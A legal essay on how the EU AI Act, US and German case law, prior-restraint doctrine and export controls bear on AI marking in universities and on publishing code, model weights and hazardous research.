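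Exam monitoring covers software that watches students during a test, in a hall or through a webcam, but not software that checks essays for plagiarism after students hand them in. Programs that estimate whether a chatbot wrote an essay are probably outside the category for the same reason, although a false result can also cause a student to fail. A student could argue, however, that a detector helps to evaluate learning outcomes if its score lowers her mark.

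Article 6(3) of the Act exempts listed systems that do only a minor job, such as translating application documents or averaging marks. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically processes personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance or behaviour. One of the Commission's examples seems to conflict with this rule. An invigilator suspects a student of copying, and an AI system trained on known cases of cheating analyses her typing and mouse movements and reports that they fit the pattern. The Commission exempts the system because it improves on a human activity that is already complete. But the invigilator had only a suspicion before the report, so the activity does not seem complete. Evaluating a student's behaviour from her keystrokes also looks a lot like profiling.

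Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that monitors online exams for forbidden notes is high-risk but lawful. If it also scored how anxious each student looked, the university would have to switch that feature off.

The ban has applied since February 2025, but the high-risk duties for education start on 2 December 2027. The amending regulation that set this later date (Council of the European Union, 2026) exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. A private business school could therefore keep using an essay-marking program from 2026 without ever taking on these duties, while a state university would have until 2030 if its country treats it as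 a public authority. The gap will probably be smaller in practice, because software companies rarely leave a language model unchanged for years.

### What the university owes

A university that uses a high-risk system will have to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained overseers, keep logs and notify the people affected. If it controls the input data, it will also have to make sure they are relevant and sufficiently representative. For example, it shouldn't feed scans of handwriting to a marking system built for typed essays.

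The university must also monitor the system. Under Article 26(5), in the European Commission's text, a deployer that has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend it and tell the provider and the market surveillance authority. Suspension during an exam period would disrupt marking, so the university needs people who can take it over. Universities that are public authorities may use only systems registered in the EU database.

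Article 27 also requires bodies governed by public law, and private bodies that provide public services, to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces this requirement among other duties. Before first use, the university must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and how students can complain. The university must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

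These duties fall on the institution and barely affect what a professor teaches. The exception is oversight, because a person with authority over the system could end up with authority over the marks. The university can avoid this by having each examiner oversee the system for her own exams.

Some systems monitor professors. The European Commission exempts software that flags lecturers whose marks depart from their usual pattern, provided that a human investigates and the software changes no marks. That seems reasonable as far as students are concerned, but the Act puts AI that evaluates employees' performance in a separate high-risk category. If a dean used the flags in an appraisal, the university would probably have to inform the lecturer and the staff representatives first.

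Universities already have a milder duty to support their staff's AI literacy, though since July the Act has specified that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

### The lecturer with her own account

If a lecturer marks essays with a chatbot she pays for herself, without the university's knowledge, the Act's exemption for personal use doesn't apply, because marking is part of her job. Either she or the university is therefore the deployer.

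The case for treating the university as the deployer is that the mark is its official act. The student has a legal relationship with the university, not with the lecturer, and a university shouldn't be able to escape its duties by deliberately not finding out which AI systems its lecturers use. The case against is that the university can't follow the instructions for a system it has never heard of, or keep logs held in someone else's account. The lecturer also isn't acting under the university's instructions and control, although the Commission's labelling guidelines assume that employees do.

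The Act doesn't settle who the deployer is. It is probably most sensible to treat the university as the deployer if it provided the chatbot or knowingly tolerated it, and the lecturer if she used it secretly or against a ban. Students would have less protection in the second case, because a lecturer acting alone isn't a public body and doesn't have to assess the effect on their fundamental rights. She would still have to give notice and keep the logs, and she could be fined personally.

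ChatGPT was not designed for marking. Schwartmann (2024), in *Autonom wie ein Tier*, reports that ChatGPT 4 gave a paper on AI in employment law a mark between 1.0, the best German grade, and 1.3, the mark the examiners had given it. One paper proves very little, but results like this will tempt lecturers with many papers to mark to use ChatGPT.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intended. Under Article 25(1), however, a deployer who repurposes a general system in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. A provider has to manage the system's risks, write technical documentation and have the system assessed for conformity before use, which no lecturer could do for an evening's marking. A court might therefore hold that occasional marking doesn't change a chatbot's purpose, and that only a more lasting use does, such as building a marking tool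 for the whole department. But then students whose lecturer marked with a chatbot would lack the protection the Act gives students whose university bought a proper marking system, so neither reading is satisfactory. A university can at least spare its staff this problem by licensing a system meant for marking and forbidding the use of others.

### Whose grade is it?

In cases that did not involve AI, American courts have already debated whether the professor or the university controls a grade, and which of them can claim academic freedom when an administrator overrules it.

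Natthu Parate, who taught civil engineering at Tennessee State University, had told a class that 90% earned an A and 80% a B. One student scored 86.4%, cheated on the final exam and handed in an altered medical note. The dean, Edward Isibor, ordered Parate to give the student an A and to sign a memorandum changing the scale. Parate first signed with a note that he was acting on instructions, then with a signature unlike his own. His department head rejected both versions, and Parate signed a third because he feared reprisals. The university later declined to renew his contract.

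In the Sixth Circuit's *Parate v. Isibor* (1989), Judge Damon Keith reasoned that a professor who assigns a letter grade sends the student a message, just as one who writes "excellent work" does. Officials therefore can't force professors to change a grade against their professional judgement. But professors have no constitutional interest in the student's final grade, so if officials had changed the mark themselves, the professor, Parate, would have had no First Amendment claim.

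The Third Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Brown v. Armenti* (2001). Robert Brown, a tenured professor at California University of Pennsylvania, failed a student who had attended three of 15 classes. The university's president ordered him to change the grade to "Incomplete". According to Brown's complaint, the university suspended him from teaching the course when he refused, and dismissed him two years later. Judge Carol Mansmann held that grading is part of how a course is taught, which is for the university to decide. Public university professors therefore have no First Amendment right to express themselves through grades.

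The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because under both rulings the university decides what grade goes on the transcript. *Parate* only prevents it from making the professor say that she agrees. That protection still has some value, because a student who gets an F from his lecturer and an A from the dean knows what each of them thought of his work. *Brown* treats the lecturer as a clerk who records the university's opinion. Mansmann's argument that judges shouldn't supervise registrars doesn't quite explain why a professor should have to put her name to a grade she thinks is false.

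Suppose a public university buys a marking system and orders its lecturers to submit the scores as their own. In Tennessee or Ohio, which are in the Sixth Circuit, a lecturer could refuse, though the university could enter the scores without her. In Pennsylvania she would have no First Amendment claim. If the university instead forbids AI marking, her First Amendment challenge would probably fail in all three states. In *Parate*, the Sixth Circuit protected a professor's judgement about a student, not her choice of tools, and accepted that universities may review how their staff mark. A lecturer who passes on a model's scores unread would struggle even under *Parate*, because she hasn't made the judgement that the court protected.

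German examiners also have discretion, but it rests on fairness to candidates. In a 1991 case brought by law candidates, the Federal Constitutional Court held that judges must check whether an answer marked wrong was defensible. Examiners keep a margin of judgement on matters such as how hard a question was and how an answer compares with the others. A judge who sees only one candidate's script can't make that comparison, and re-marking it in isolation would be unfair to the other candidates.

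An examiner's margin of discretion depends on her having formed her own view. In one common model at German universities, assistants mark the scripts first, usually against a model answer, and the examiner then reads them and judges for herself. A language model could probably take the assistant's place on the same terms, except where exam rules require the examiner to mark without help, as they do for the specialist part of some law degrees. If the examiner signs marks without reading the scripts, a student can argue that nobody exercised the discretion, and a court has no reason to defer to a judgement that no examiner made.

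Supporters of AI marking can fairly answer that human examiners are inconsistent too. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* cites a survey in which 81.63% of respondents thought law exams weren't marked objectively. This is a good argument for giving examiners a second opinion from a model, but it doesn't show that the model's opinion is better.

### Laws and purchases that change the classroom

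Illinois's *Public Act 104-0201*, in force since 1 January 2026, requires community colleges to have a qualified faculty member teach each course. A course may not use AI "as the sole source of instruction" in place of that teacher, but faculty may still use AI to support their teaching. The governor signed the act on 15 August 2025 after lobbying by a faculty union, according to CCCTU's *HB 1859 Is Now Law*. The bill's Senate sponsor wanted to protect teachers' jobs as well as students' education, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Porfirio works to shield students, teachers from artificial intelligence instructors*, which adds that California passed a similar law in 2024.

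The Illinois act is easy to defend because a state can set staffing rules for its own colleges, and the act doesn't restrict professors or tell anyone what to say in class. The same rule for private universities would be more contentious, since deciding who may teach is one of the four university freedoms Justice Frankfurter listed.

The rule is also modest. A college could appoint a qualified lecturer who gives one class a month and leaves the rest to a chatbot, because the chatbot would not be the sole source of instruction. The act doesn't mention grading either, so a model could mark every assignment. The EU AI Act regulates marking closely but doesn't require a human to teach the course.

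Faculty also object to AI that their own university has chosen. In February 2025 California State University announced that it would give ChatGPT to its staff and more than 460,000 students, and some of its professors criticised the cost at a time when campuses were cutting courses. They had little basis for a constitutional claim, because the university wasn't making lecturers say anything and deciding which software to buy is ordinary management. A faculty union can try to bargain over the effects on its members' work, which is probably more useful to them than relying on *Parate*. A lecturer would have a stronger claim if the university required her to assign the chatbot in class, but outside the Sixth Circuit she would have to overcome rulings like *Brown*, under which the university decides how a course is taught.

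### Two hundred essays

Suppose a professor at a European state university uses a language model to score 200 essays that count towards the final mark, and then signs the marks. The university has licensed the model as a marking system, and the high-risk duties already apply to it.

Her signature doesn't take the system out of the high-risk category. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that the Act requires human involvement in high-risk systems and that this involvement doesn't affect how they are classified. The Commission's draft specifically treats systems that propose grades as high-risk, which weakens any argument that the model only prepares her assessment.

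How she checks the marks before signing matters a great deal. Suppose the model is wrong by a full grade on eight of the 200 essays, and she rereads 20 chosen at random. The chance that she picks none of the eight is about 42%. If she finds only one, the other seven students keep the wrong mark unless she checks the remaining essays. Marking every essay from scratch at 15 minutes each would take her 50 hours. Reading each one with the model's score and reasons beside it might take six minutes, or 20 hours in all, and would be much easier to defend as oversight than rereading a sample.

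Data-protection law already imposes similar limits. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions with legal or similarly serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for consent, contracts and specific laws. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can be such a decision if somebody else relies heavily on it. A final mark that decides whether a student graduates could well have serious enough effects, and an AI-generated mark would still count as automated if an examiner signed it without reviewing it.

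| Duty | Who owes it | Could the professor resist it in court? |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy | The university | It doesn't restrict her |
| Protect the students' data and ensure a human decision | The university, and the professor too if she uploads essays to a private account | No |
| Follow the instructions and monitor the system | The university, which will rely on her to do it | Very unlikely |
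| Assign a trained overseer | The university | Possibly, if somebody else could change her marks |
| Keep logs for at least six months | The university | Only for material unrelated to the marking |
| Tell students that AI helped to mark them | The university | Very unlikely |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights | The university | It doesn't restrict her |
| Meet a provider's duties | The vendor, unless she uses a general chatbot instead | Yes, by arguing that occasional marking doesn't change the chatbot's purpose |

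Most of these duties would survive a challenge because they protect students, whose careers depend on their marks, and require little of the professor beyond the time she should already spend on the essays. The training might take her a day. Under the proportionality test, a court would have trouble finding a milder rule that protected students equally well.

The professor's strongest case is against an overseer from the administration who could change individual marks. In Germany she could rely on the freedom of teaching and on the rule that the examiner must make the assessment. The university could answer that someone must be able to correct a faulty system. A court could address both concerns by letting the overseer stop the software and send the essays back, while leaving the new marks to the professor or another examiner in her subject.

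## Limits on publishing code, models and hazardous findings

A duty to keep logs takes up a professor's time but still lets her publish what she likes, whereas a rule that makes her wait for permission can keep her work from the public altogether. American lawyers call such a rule a prior restraint, meaning an order or licensing scheme that stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards.

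Courts distrust prior restraints partly because an official who blocks an article only has to predict harm, and nobody else can judge whether the prediction was reasonable. If the state instead prosecutes an editor after publication, it has to prove its case, and readers have already seen the article. A demand for records doesn't block publication, because a newspaper can print its next story while it argues with the inspector.

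### The Pentagon Papers and the hydrogen bomb

In June 1971 *The New York Times*, followed by *The Washington Post*, began printing parts of a classified study of U.S. decision-making on Vietnam. The government sued, and the *Times* had to stop printing them for about two weeks until the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for both papers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court held that any prior restraint faces a "heavy presumption" against its validity and that the government hadn't overcome it.

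The justices didn't agree on a test. Teaching American History's *New York Times Co. v. United States* lists six concurring opinions and three dissents. Later courts often quote Justice Potter Stewart, who would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan wanted proof that publication would cause something comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea.

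Eight years later, in March 1979, Judge Robert Warren barred *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the explanation together from unclassified sources and interviews. The government had offered to rewrite the article without the secret parts, but the magazine refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts the disclosure of nuclear weapons data, and also found that the government had met Stewart's test.

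Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe press freedom, but wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* quotes him. By that reasoning, the state wins whenever it can describe a large enough disaster, however unlikely. Stewart's words "surely" and "immediate" should prevent this. Warren thought the article might help a country build the bomb sooner, which is a real harm but hardly an immediate one, since the country would still need plutonium, engineers and years of work.

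The magazine asked the judge to reconsider because the article's three key concepts (separate stages, compression and radiation coupling) were already public. He refused. Newspapers then published the information, and the government abandoned the case. *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine had been silent on the subject for more than six months. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, so the case is weak authority for a government seeking another one.

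The European Court of Human Rights examines prior restraints with particular care but does not presume them invalid. In *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991), it accepted injunctions against newspaper reports on *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer, but only for the period before the book came out in the United States, because its contents were no longer secret after that.

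### When a program is also an explanation

Unlike Morland's article, a computer program can carry out a method as well as explain it, so American judges had to decide whether publishing a program is speech at all.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of encryption software, which hides messages from anyone without the key, because foreign armies and criminals could use it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence because foreigners might read it. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and couldn't encrypt anything without a component that it left out. Bernstein meant it partly as a joke about the rules, which controlled encryption programs but not the widely available functions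 from which anyone could build one.

Daniel Bernstein won two to one in the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government objected that code can also control a computer. Fletcher answered that speech stays protected even when it has a useful function, because computers would soon obey spoken commands too.

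She then compared the licensing scheme with the *Freedman* rules for film censors. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but the limit did not apply if they referred the application to the President, and no court could review a refusal. The court therefore held the scheme unconstitutional without deciding whether a better one would be lawful.

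Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics like Bernstein use code to discuss ideas, but pointed out that most people want encryption code to keep their messages secret. He saw code as a building tool and would have let Bernstein argue only that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to him.

The full court withdrew Fletcher's opinion less than five months later, in September 1999, to rehear the case (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 9th Cir. 1999). Lawyers still quote the opinion, but it is not binding. In January 2000 the government loosened the rules to let people put publicly available encryption source code online without a licence, provided they told the government where to find it. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but lost in 2003 for lack of standing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*.

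The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) remains a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The government let him export a printed chapter of his textbook containing such code, but said that an electronic copy could need a licence. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code, which it compared to a musical score that few people can read. But because code also makes computers do things, the court chose intermediate scrutiny, under which the government would have to show that the harms were real and that its rule would reduce them. The court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

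The newest appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is less generous to people who publish code. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on 3D printers. New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state files that can program a printer to make gun parts, unless the recipient is a registered or licensed manufacturer. Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the company's argument that all code is speech. She thought the comparison with music failed because some code does nothing except run a machine, and nobody can use a score in a purely functional way.

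Under Krause's test, a court has to look at the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and why. The company lost because its complaint described the files too vaguely for anyone to apply the test. In August, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". A university that posts code with a paper would have a much easier time under Krause's test, since it can name the scholars who will read the code and explain what they will learn from it.

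### A bird flu paper and an export licence

The best-known European dispute over publishing dangerous research also began with export law. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam altered H5N1, a bird flu virus, so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems resemble ours. Fouchier wanted to publish the study in the American journal *Science*. The findings could help health officials recognise dangerous mutations in wild viruses, but they could also help someone make a virus that might cause a pandemic.

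The Dutch government treated sending the manuscript abroad as an export under a 2009 EU regulation on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. According to the European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015), nobody was sure whether he would have needed permission to publish in a European journal.

In April 2012 Fouchier said he would never apply for a permit to publish a scientific manuscript and called the demand censorship, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 if he published without one, and eventually applied under protest. The minister granted the permit that month after weighing the freedom of research and publication, health, safety and an American advisory board's support for publication, according to CIDRAP's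 *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. The paper appeared on 22 June, seven weeks after *Nature* had published a similar study by a rival group, and the European virologists blamed the permit for the delay.

Erasmus then asked the courts to rule that it had never needed a licence, since the regulation exempts basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. It held that judges should read these exceptions strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work is basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. Pandora Report's *New developments in legal battle over H5N1 research* (2013) reports Fouchier's complaint that the government was putting Dutch scientists at a disadvantage and limiting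 their academic freedom.

The Dutch court had a point that scientists should not decide for themselves whether an exception applies, because that would leave little of the rule. Its strict reading of the exceptions is harder to defend, since European courts normally interpret limits on fundamental rights narrowly. The court instead narrowed the exceptions that protected science from such a limit, so a biologist unsure whether one applied would have to ask the ministry before publishing.

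In the summer of 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal annulled the judgment without settling any of this. It found that the lower court should never have heard the case, because Erasmus had applied for the licence and received it, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Scientists who obtain a licence therefore can't challenge the requirement, while those who publish without one risk prison. American law, by contrast, lets a speaker challenge a licensing scheme without applying first, as Bernstein and Junger did.

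The EU replaced the regulation in 2021 but kept both exceptions, so another court could face the same question.

### Published research and model weights in export law

American export rules exclude more research than the Dutch court's reading did. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations don't cover most technology and software that their owners have published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions. They also exclude fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. Researchers lose this exclusion for as long as they agree that a sponsor may block publication for commercial or security reasons.

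The fundamental-research exclusion matters even inside a laboratory, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the United States counts as an export. Without the exclusion, a professor might need a licence to show a foreign doctoral student some of their unpublished joint work. Bernstein couldn't use either exclusion because the government had withheld them from encryption software.

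The publication exclusion has an odd result for AI models. The Commerce Department's January 2025 rule introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep them private, as WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains. But the rule did not cover weights that a developer had published for everyone, according to the National Law Review. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

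The government went further in June 2026, though only against one company. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person, including its own employees, access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials worried that users could bypass the safeguards that limit the models' use for cyberattacks. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The government didn't make the order public at first, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). It withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June.

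Anthropic's customers used the models on the company's servers and never received the weights, so it is debatable whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The order therefore gives little guidance on a university that wants to publish its weights. The government's other recent measures give little guidance either. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) points out that the measures that followed the release of the Chinese model Kimi concerned fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, not open weights themselves. The rule of November 2026 covers chips, data centres and remote computing, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

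So an American university can apparently still post an open model without an export licence. But Khawam notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. This is the best argument for acting before release, because a state that waits for harm can punish the developer but can't recall the copies.

### Are weights tools or speech?

A law on releasing model weights is much easier to defend if weights aren't speech. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights function mainly as instructions for machines, whereas programmers use source code to exchange ideas. A person who opens a file of several billion numbers learns nothing from reading it. Nelson's objection to Bernstein is more convincing for weights than for source code, since nearly everybody who downloads weights wants to run the model.

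Others see the whole system as a tool. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that general AI systems help people compose or refine expression, but also do things that express nothing, such as designing proteins. The First Amendment protects tools for expression less than speech itself. The law professor Peter Salib similarly thinks AI outputs have no protected speaker behind them. He compares rules on AI with rules on loudspeakers, which courts still review, but less strictly. Even on this view, courts would strike down a law that forbade models to criticise the government.

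A reply in Lawfare holds that language models are a special case because their makers build them out of human expression and train them to reproduce it. It argues that the models therefore have a claim to count as "pure speech", so strict scrutiny should apply. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* relies instead on Americans' right to receive information, whatever its source.

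The argument about readers supports protection for what a model writes, but that doesn't mean the state can never regulate the file that produces the writing. The argument about expression also doesn't cover a model trained only on protein sequences. Still, weights may be protected even if they are a tool. Ink and paper are tools, and the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on them because it fell on the press. Some researchers also download weights to study how a model works inside, which a written description wouldn't let them do. Under Krause's test, a court could treat the same file as speech when a laboratory shares it for such research and as a product when a company ships it inside an app.

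### Notify, test or ask permission

Suppose a university laboratory in Pennsylvania, where Krause's ruling binds federal trial courts, has trained a model that finds security flaws in software. It wants to release the weights, the training code and a paper. The state could demand that it notify an agency, test the model or obtain a licence.

A duty to notify is the easiest to defend. Suppose a laboratory must tell the agency 14 days before releasing a model what the model is and which of its dangerous abilities the laboratory knows about. The agency can't stop the release. This resembles the notices people sent when posting encryption code after 2000. The two weeks delay publication, but they give software makers time to repair flaws the model can find. The state couldn't easily justify the same delay for a paper that only describes the results, so the law should exempt such papers. A European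 court would probably accept the notice too, since the German judges who upheld the Genetic Engineering Act gave little weight to the burden of notifying.

A testing requirement costs more, but it isn't a licence if the laboratory runs the tests itself, reports the results and then decides whether to publish. If a court treats the weights as partly expressive, the state would have to show under *Junger* that the danger is real and that testing would reduce it. It could probably do so for a model that finds security flaws, but not for one that classifies galaxies. If the approved test costs $200,000 and the laboratory's whole grant is $300,000, the rule prevents publication as effectively as a refusal would. The subject of the test matters even more than its price. Testing whether a model can break into a network concerns its function, but testing its answers about elections concerns the content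 of its output and would face strict scrutiny.

Once an agency has to approve the results, the duty becomes a licence. If weights are only a tool, the state could require a licence much as it does for other dangerous products. If they are speech, the law would need at least the safeguards that the scheme in *Bernstein* lacked: clear grounds for refusal, a short deadline and quick review by a court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. This is good advice because the safeguards would be a small burden for a competent agency and would save the scheme if a court later ruled that weights are speech.

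In the European Union, a licence requirement for releasing models might pass the proportionality test if it covered only a few dangerous abilities, as might a licence requirement for dangerous experiments. A requirement covering every model a university releases would probably fail, because most of those models endanger nobody. The annulled Dutch judgment does not settle how an exception for basic research would apply. The AI Act does not require a licence to release a model, but posting a model may end its research exemption under the Act.

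The paper causes the most trouble for any licensing scheme. If it explains the training method in enough detail, a company or foreign government with enough computing power could rebuild the model without the weights, so an agency that refused a licence for the weights would be tempted to block the paper too. In the United States, the agency would then have to meet the test from the Pentagon Papers case, whatever the courts decide about weights. If someone else had already posted a model that finds the same flaws, the agency would be in the government's position in 1979, trying to protect a secret that others had already published.
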